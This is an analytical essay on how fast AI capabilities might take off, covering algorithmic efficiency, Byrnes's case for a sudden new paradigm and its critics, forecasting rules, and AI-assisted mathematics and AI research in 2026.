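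Developers can also give a finished model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code, or train it a little further. Byrnes describes a method called YaRN that lets a model trained mostly on short texts handle long ones, with much less training than starting again would take. According to Epoch AI's summary of earlier research, single techniques applied after the main training usually have a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 30. That is a larger gain than any of the small design changes in the ablations produced, but the measures differ, because the ablations track error in predicting text and these techniques aim at particular tasks.

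Byrnes doesn't count reasoning and similar training as gains in efficiency, because they change what a model does rather than how much compute it needs to learn. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the post's first version, objected that they can count, since a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. That comparison works for school mathematics, where a larger model could eventually catch up, but not for tasks that no model of any size could do without the extra training.

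DeepSeek built R1, its cheaper rival to o1, on V3, a general model it had released less than a month before. The company later reported that the extra training for R1 cost about $294,000, compared with over $5 million for V3's main training run. A developer that already has a strong model may be able to add a major new ability for about a twentieth of what the main training run cost.

A test before release gives only a lower limit on what a model may later do, because it measures the model with the prompts, tools and training known at the time. If someone finds a better technique a year later, every copy of the model may become more capable, including copies that the developer cannot recall because it published the weights.

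### What slows a jump

The first obstacle is that a good idea may look bad in a small test. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the LSTM would beat the transformer below roughly 10¹³ operations. One modern chip does that many in a fraction of a second, so researchers could easily see the transformer's advantage. A method that overtook the transformer only at 10²⁴ operations would look worse in every experiment a university could afford, and few companies would risk a huge run on it.

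Many ideas also look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Forethought cites a study which found that removing low-quality text before training helps when compute is scarce but does harm when compute is plentiful. Developers therefore need to run a series of increasingly expensive tests before they can trust a result. They also need to tune the new method, since others have spent years tuning the one it competes with.

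Hardware is a second obstacle. AI chips do many similar calculations at once, which suits the transformer but not methods that must work one step at a time. A new method may therefore cut the number of operations a hundredfold but cut time and cost much less. Byrnes guesses that better code can make a hasty first version about 20 times as efficient on the same chips. A method with a hundredfold gain that started with such inefficient code would be only five times better in practice until engineers improved the code.

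Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* shows that good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at scale, so they reduced its need for compute without removing it.

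Data can also run short. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, predicts that developers will run out of new text between 2028 and 2031 and that this will slow progress. Patel and Han point out that developers can select only so much from a fixed stock of data, though they have no particular reason to think AI-written text won't add to it. A method that learned well from less data, or from its own experience, would avoid this limit.

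These obstacles help explain why the time between an idea and its first large effect varies so much.

| Idea | First shown | First large effect | Delay | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences between answers (modern form) | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | Early language models too weak to benefit |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 years | Needed far larger training runs |
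| Step-by-step prompting | January 2022 | Minerva, June 2022 | 5 months | Little delay, since large models existed |
| Reasoning training at scale | Mid-2023 | o1, September 2024 | Over a year | Development inside one company |

The two ideas from 2017 needed larger models than existed at the time, while the two later ones could start from existing models. Four successful ideas are too few to establish a trend, and the table leaves out published ideas that nobody has yet tried at the scale where they would work.

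## Could an undiscovered method lead to superintelligence within months?

The largest jump anyone defends in detail would come from an undiscovered method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects a different method to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people at nearly everything within two years, and possibly within a week. A small group would build it with little money, and almost nobody else would expect it. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

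### Byrnes's four premises

Byrnes uses the brain to argue that a better learning method exists and is still undiscovered. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. People have invented farming, computers and rockets with the same design of brain, though evolution prepared them for none of these. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and no simulation based on them has practical uses.

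He also thinks the method is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and their developers make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

His third premise is that the method will need very little compute. He guesses that training a system to human level will take a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100 chips and to finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of full speed, ten chips would perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, or about a four-thousandth of GPT-4's total, so the two guesses are roughly consistent.

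The last premise is the most unusual. Byrnes thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the method's first impressive result from superintelligence. An impressive result might be real help with AI research, a large new market, or just visible intelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

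This difference comes from how the systems learn. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating what people have written, but Byrnes thinks it then struggles to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching human level would be the hard part, because any obstacle that could stop the system above that level would already have stopped it below. Once the system reached human level, developers could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn.

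Byrnes's upper limit is 30 person-years, which would take a team of 15 two years. At his lower limit, a single training run would pass both thresholds.

### Why the argument doesn't need self-improvement

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on AI improving itself. A formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shows why Byrnes's doesn't:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

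Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has an agreed unit, but the formula shows that progress can be fast because the effort is enormous or because the problem is easy. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI systems take over the research and their effort rises even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low for the new method, so an ordinary small team would be enough for fast progress.

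The work needed to close the gap can be measured roughly in person-years. If it takes 30 person-years, 30 researchers can finish in a year without help from AI. If it takes three million, the same 30 would need 100,000 years, and finishing in one year would take the equivalent of three million researchers, which only AI could supply.

Byrnes agrees that the new systems would eventually do excellent AI research, and that this could shorten the last part of the takeoff. But he thinks a system that good at research would already be that good at everything else, so the critical point would have passed. Evidence that self-improvement will be slow therefore barely weakens his argument, and critics have to dispute its premises instead.

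### Does the brain show that a better method exists?

The brain proves that some physical system can do what people do. It is less clear that people learn by a better method than those developers already have. A common argument that they do is that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, answers that the teenager has already had about two decades of something like pre-training. In the discussion, Byrnes accepted that the comparison is unfair but said his point was that AGI does not exist yet, which the post's author accepted.

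Brains might also learn from less data because they have far more connections than language models have weights. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* checks this explanation against DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which imply that even an infinitely large network would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error. The commenter estimates that people learn from a thousand to a million times less data than language models, so size leaves a factor of at least a hundred unexplained. A lifetime of earlier experience or evolved abilities could account for some of it.

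Other critics think developers have already found much of what the cortex does. One reader of Byrnes's essay cites Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as saying that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader adds that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better. To the reader, this suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the limit might come from the approach they all share.

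A bigger weakness is the assumption that language models won't reach superintelligence first. Byrnes states this belief in the essay but deliberately does not argue for it. In early 2026 he said that the models keep improving, so "plateau" had never been the right word, but that they still struggle with work unlike anything in their training data. If he is wrong about this limit, language models could reach superintelligence before anyone finds the method he has in mind.

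### Could a rich industry have missed it?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety plan for Google DeepMind that assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far ahead of the compute, data and research effort that go into them. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grew quickly.

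One argument against such a jump is that large jumps are rare in any field where people work hard to improve one thing. Thousands of researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If a system needs all the solutions, a breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. With 100 equal and independent contributions, for example, the random variation relative to the total is a tenth as large as with one. Real contributions are only partly independent, so this effect is weaker in practice. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes large ones harder to find later.

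A new paradigm would also be hard to fund. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current one, and an unproven method is a slow and risky investment. But as training costs rise, a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive.

This argument works well for improvements to today's methods, which most of the researchers work on, but less well for a method outside them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently large paradigm shift could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and would require them to fundamentally reconsider their plan. If nearly all the money goes to language models, the industry's size is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone has searched elsewhere.

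Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His exceptions include Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and he doubted that even billions of dollars would necessarily have done so. A proof was found with AI in November 2026. The 167-year wait still supports his point that an answer can stay hidden while many capable people look for it. But the proof came soon after companies had spent heavily on AI, so the example no longer shows that money cannot buy such an answer.

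Simplicity is not enough to make a jump likely either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a jump, including the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. The paper's counterargument is that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument would become convincing if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. Byrnes's point about the genome is some evidence that intelligence is that simple, but he offers only a few examples of very simple inventions causing jumps. AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, though it treats the question as open.

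### Would a weaker version come first?

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already transform the world. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist but doubted that its effects would be nearly as large. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable. An hour before Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but was producing far less power. Similarly, an earlier digital currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled less than a tenth as many transactions.

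Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump in ability is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly the same kind of brain as people but can do far less. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and a trait that is not under selection can change suddenly as a side effect. Developers do select for usefulness, so AI should become useful more steadily. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that people may owe much of their success to language, which lets a whole population share inventions, rather than to vastly better individual brains.

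Yudkowsky replies that evolution's aim doesn't matter. A small number of genetic changes gave people abilities in many fields at once, so such changes are possible, and AI researchers might find one. This shows that a sudden gain could happen, not that it is likely. Developers, unlike evolution, would have good reason to keep and sell a system that had made only part of the gain. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that criticises Christiano's answer in detail, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree less than it seems, since Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

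AI Impacts considers a related idea, that AGI might "start high", just as the first aeroplane was 40 feet wide and nobody had to build tiny ones first. Wingspan matters little, though. People have usually made some progress on important measures by other means, so a revolutionary new ability should also cause a jump in an older measure, such as the power to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare.

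Byrnes expects the new method to get little attention until it can do things language models can't. As language models improve, the new method has to be more capable before anyone notices it, so it would be closer to superintelligence by then. The jump above the general trend in AI would be smaller, but people would have less warning about this kind of system.

One reader objected that even an algorithm short enough to fit in the genome might contain 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works through small steps that each help the animal, so each innovation should be useful by itself. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a partial set would probably do nothing that language models can't already do. Another reader compared the problem to copying a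 modern steam engine piece by piece. The copy may not work until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the modern engine through many cruder working engines. This comparison supports Byrnes's reply if researchers copy the brain, but not if they invent the method step by step.

### Could developers combine the new method with imitation?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the most detailed reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to combine an early version of any new method with what they already have. People may learn little by direct imitation, but an AI system could be trained extensively this way, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations on the best human data. The system would then be useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and the takeoff would be smoother.

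Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. A language model learns to say what people say in a given context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and forcing her to repeat it would not help her understand. Greenblatt answered that the brain's algorithm need not be able to learn directly from examples of what people say, as long as engineers can find some way to benefit from them.

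The history of Go supports Greenblatt. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human games, and only a later version learned entirely from scratch. Developers combined imitation with learning from play first because that worked sooner. Byrnes himself compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies language models will automate much of human work before the new method appears, and that the new method will then take a year or two and vast amounts of compute to surpass the best people.

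### How long would the last stretch take?

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name a bottleneck that holds the method back for years after it first looks impressive. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works.

Greenblatt expects the first version of a new method to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and progress from there to take time. He measures that progress in standard deviations of human ability and estimates how much compute it would need. In Go, ten times as much compute raised AlphaZero by roughly two to four standard deviations. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in compute to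 add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best people. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

Whether a 40,000-fold increase in computation is a lot depends on the starting point. If a run of the size Byrnes imagines, 5 × 10²¹ operations, produced a system as able as a skilled person, scaling it up 40,000 times would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 300,000 H100s could complete that in about three weeks.

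Greenblatt's starting point gives a very different result. A comment in the same discussion puts the compute of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A method 1,000 times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best people. Another three standard deviations would take about 300 times as much, or roughly 10²⁹, well beyond the largest runs so far. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found a run of about that size could be feasible by 2030. Limited compute alone could then delay this last gain by several years, unless researchers improved the method quickly.

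The prediction of a takeoff within months depends heavily on the method needing little compute, which is the premise Byrnes defends least. He refers readers to an earlier post for his reasons, which rest on his own views about what the brain calculates.

In June 2025, Greenblatt gave a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group built powerful AI. He calls this figure unstable and says he might raise it a little out of respect for people who disagree. He thought a less extreme jump was more likely. He gave a 10% chance of an advance worth at least two years of AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute, before AI could fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of one before AI far beyond human level.

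He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against Byrnes's picture, because people who expected gradual progress predicted it and Yudkowsky did not. But he considers that evidence weak, about two to one, which would lower someone's probability of a sudden takeoff from one half to one third.

### When might a new method arrive?

Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows. He points out that deep learning was a neglected field as recently as 2012, and that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models.

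In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate on Lindy's law, which gives a method *T* years old a *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*) chance of having a successor within *t* years. The formula assumes that we are observing the method at a random point in its life. There is then a one-in-four chance that the method is in the last quarter of its life, with at most a third of its current age left. A nine-year-old method therefore has a one-in-four chance of having a successor within three years.

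| Years from 2026 | Advance as important as the transformer (*T* = 9) | Advance as important as deep learning (*T* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 74% | 61% |

The rule's forecast of the date is much less certain than Byrnes's. It gives less than a 40% chance that either advance will come between 5 and 25 years from now.

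The rule assumes that people ask about a method's successor at a random moment in the method's life. This is doubtful, because they ask once the method has become dominant. The rule also ignores how well the method is still working. In 2018 the rule would have given an even chance of a successor to the transformer by 2019, and in 2020 an even chance by 2023, but nearly all leading models still use the transformer. These misses don't refute the rule, which always gives dates that are too early when someone applies it near the start of a method's long life.

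The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning training in 2024, and the rule gives a one-in-four chance of another advance of that size within eight months. But Byrnes is waiting for someone to discover how the cortex learns. If people have been searching for about fifty years, the chance of finding it reaches one in four only after almost 17 more years.

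An advance as important as the transformer may also fall short of AGI. Suppose AGI needs two such advances, and they arrive independently at a steady rate that gives a 25% chance of at least one within three years. The chance of both arriving in that time is about 3%.

Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests because the number of AI researchers is growing fast. Later discoveries in a field tend to be harder, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this. If research effort has grown by 30% a year since 2017 and continues to, and we measure the transformer's age in effort instead of years, the one-in-four point arrives after one year instead of three. But this applies only to effort spent on finding new methods, and most new researchers work on improving the current one.

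Alexander also expects less delay between discovery and use. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers to do that. He thinks the leading companies already have proposals for new paradigms.

One reader of Byrnes's essay drew the opposite conclusion about timing, arguing that if language models stall, the main reason for expecting AGI soon disappears, and that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another reader replied that researchers can now run many experiments, each using about as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if current progress stalls.

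### Would a new method just continue the old trend?

Alexander thinks that even if language models can't reach AGI, extrapolating their progress may still be the best way to forecast AGI. In his view, past paradigms let developers keep scaling once the previous method no longer turned compute into results efficiently. While language models still improve with scale, companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives, after which progress would resume from the same level and at the same rate.

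The recent past partly supports him. Neither the transformer nor reasoning training caused a large jump in general ability. But progress on Epoch AI's combined index has been almost twice as fast since about when reasoning models appeared.

His argument works best when developers already know about the new method and keep comparing it with the old one. They would switch when it became slightly better, so the switch would cause no jump in capability. If nobody discovers the method until long after it could have overtaken language models, it may be far ahead of them the first time someone runs it at scale. The transformer would have caused such a jump if nobody had found it until 2026. Byrnes expects something similar, because he thinks the missing method could already run on hardware that tens of thousands of groups can afford.

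## Can AI systems make the next breakthrough themselves?

Lindy's law assumes that the search for new methods goes on much as before. AI could change that by doing some of the searching. In 2026, AI settled several mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. It also does a growing share of the work in AI research, but people still supply most of the main ideas.

### How AI settled two famous problems

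Prime numbers become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these points, apart from some that are easy to describe, lie on a single line.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that in the attempt the model unexpectedly proved that at least 67.2% of the points lie on the line, up from the 41.6% proved previously. The result built on decades of earlier work. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that limits how far the points can be from the line.

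Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof on 20 November. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes how they divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

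He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Independent specialists confirmed it the next day. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it, so mathematicians don't yet know why the hypothesis is true.

The invariant subspace problem has a much shorter solution. A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator never moves vectors out of. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are defined, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without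 one, but only on more general spaces.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample for Hilbert space that an internal Claude model had found. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. The construction starts with finite-dimensional spaces and operators that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. It then joins these pieces into ever larger systems, with small adjustments so that the operators approach a limit. This limit is an operator on the infinite-dimensional space, and it has no invariant subspace of the required kind.

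The Lean version has fewer than 4,000 lines, and *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed it with three separate proof checkers. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation that people can follow. The answer contradicts two 2023 papers, one by Enflo, that claimed to prove the opposite.

### New ideas or a wider search?

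Some of AI's discoveries come mainly from trying more possibilities than a person could. In July 2026 a Claude model found a formula that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, a statement from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this did not change his view of what AI can do, because machines can easily check huge numbers of formulas (quoted in The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*).

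AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and repeatedly improve programs, has a similar record. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any single result in a few months, so the system's advantage was in covering many fields at once.

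The Riemann proof is harder to classify. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who thinks OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combines many familiar ideas in a way nobody had managed before. His first impression is that the full proof uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much is existing technique.

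Either way, the timing surprised people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. People might have found a proof without AI, since mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without it.

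Even if the proof turns out to contain only known techniques, it would matter for forecasting breakthroughs, because it would mean that a system able to combine enough existing ideas can reach results that experts thought needed a new theory. The transformer was partly a combination of existing ideas, since earlier translation networks already compared words with one another.

But a proof is much easier to check than a method for training AI. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject them all using little compute. To test a training method, researchers have to train models with it, often at several scales.

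The public record fits this difference. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares rates of discovery in several fields. It reports a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic change in optimisations, the category closest to better training methods. The comparison dates from August, so it misses the 706 mathematical results that OpenAI released together in October and the weaknesses that two laboratories later found in widely used cryptography. It also covers only published discoveries, and companies have good reasons to keep better training methods secret.

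### What AI contributes to AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI performs in AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

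Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. This is a serious weakness because reinforcement learning depends on good environments.

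The overall rise may exaggerate how much the agents improved. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from a change in the tasks. Some work that looks finished also contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

A breakthrough depends more on who has the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers working on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers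 in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

These are a few people's recollections, and OpenAI does not say how much the ideas were worth. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. People still decided which ideas to pursue.

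Anthropic provides stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considers that figure very uncertain.

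The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected such a large effect. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't check the result properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI improves fastest.

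Reasoning models could also have caused some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits them with faster progress on three of four measures. But they cannot easily explain all of METR's result, because its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included the first of these models.

The acceleration may also be smaller elsewhere. OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two indexes use different tests.

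### Has AI found a better way to train AI?

AI systems have made few documented advances in AI, and the measured gains are small. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01, smaller than the gain from almost any component in the transformer ablations.

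Anthropic tested whether AI could find a whole training method. TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* reports that the company asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an alignment problem: how a weak model can best teach a stronger one. Each copy had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their methods from 0, for no improvement, to 1. After five days and $18,000 of computing, the copies had a nearly perfect score and had beaten a human research team.

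Anthropic then tried the winning method on a production model and found no statistically significant improvement. This result shows why a high score on a small-scale test is weak evidence of a breakthrough. One failure doesn't show that AI-found methods never transfer, though, and many human ideas also fail to transfer.

The public cases probably understate what AI has found. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had withheld details of what drives its speed-up, partly because they could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

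### When progress would feed on itself

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe research with a formula like this:

growth rate of efficiency = *k* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, but *λ* is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. The ratio *λ* ÷ *β* is called *r*.

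Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A* to the power *λ* − *β*. It rises over time if *r* is greater than 1 and falls if *r* is less than 1.

The table shows the case where *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

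| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | About 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Just over 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 20 months |

Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken literally, this means progress in chess software would slow down even if programs did all the research. But the threshold for acceleration, 1, is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the estimate doesn't rule acceleration out. Their estimates for other kinds of software are even more uncertain. Chess programs also take much less computing power to test than language models, so the result may not apply to AI research.

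To estimate *r* for language models, researchers need to know how fast efficiency and research effort have grown, and they disagree widely about efficiency growth. The model assumes fixed hardware, so the relevant rate is efficiency growth with compute held fixed. In Forethought's reconstruction, that rate is only slightly more than half the measured rate. Using it would lower an estimate of *r* from 1.5 to about 0.8, for example.

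The model also assumes that AI does all the research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about an argument by the economist Tom Cunningham, points out that AI can do useful research without people and still run into diminishing returns. A company would then use agents for the discoveries they can make cheaply and people for the rest. Progress would speed up while the agents worked through the easier discoveries, but it might not keep accelerating unless AI could also replace the people.

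Work that AI can't yet speed up limits how much AI can accelerate progress overall. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right for some kinds of work, a company that did half its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed would progress only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

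### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. A million AI systems doing research could have far more ideas than a company has chips to test. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

The growth model can include this limit. Suppose doubling both the number of researchers and the compute for experiments doubles research effort, while doubling the researchers alone raises it by only 41%. Effort then grows with the square root of the number of researchers. With experimental compute fixed, progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2.

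The reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Useful experimental compute then grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. AI can also avoid wasted runs by catching mistakes early and choosing more informative experiments.

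Better software can help AI systems find ideas that researchers can test in small models. It doesn't help with an idea whose advantage appears only at the largest scale, because testing that idea would still take every available chip. AI systems could have found the transformer with modest experiments, because its advantage already showed in small models.

So far, limited compute has not prevented acceleration at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute for three months to keep the best coding agents, but this doesn't show how useful further agents would be without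 more chips.

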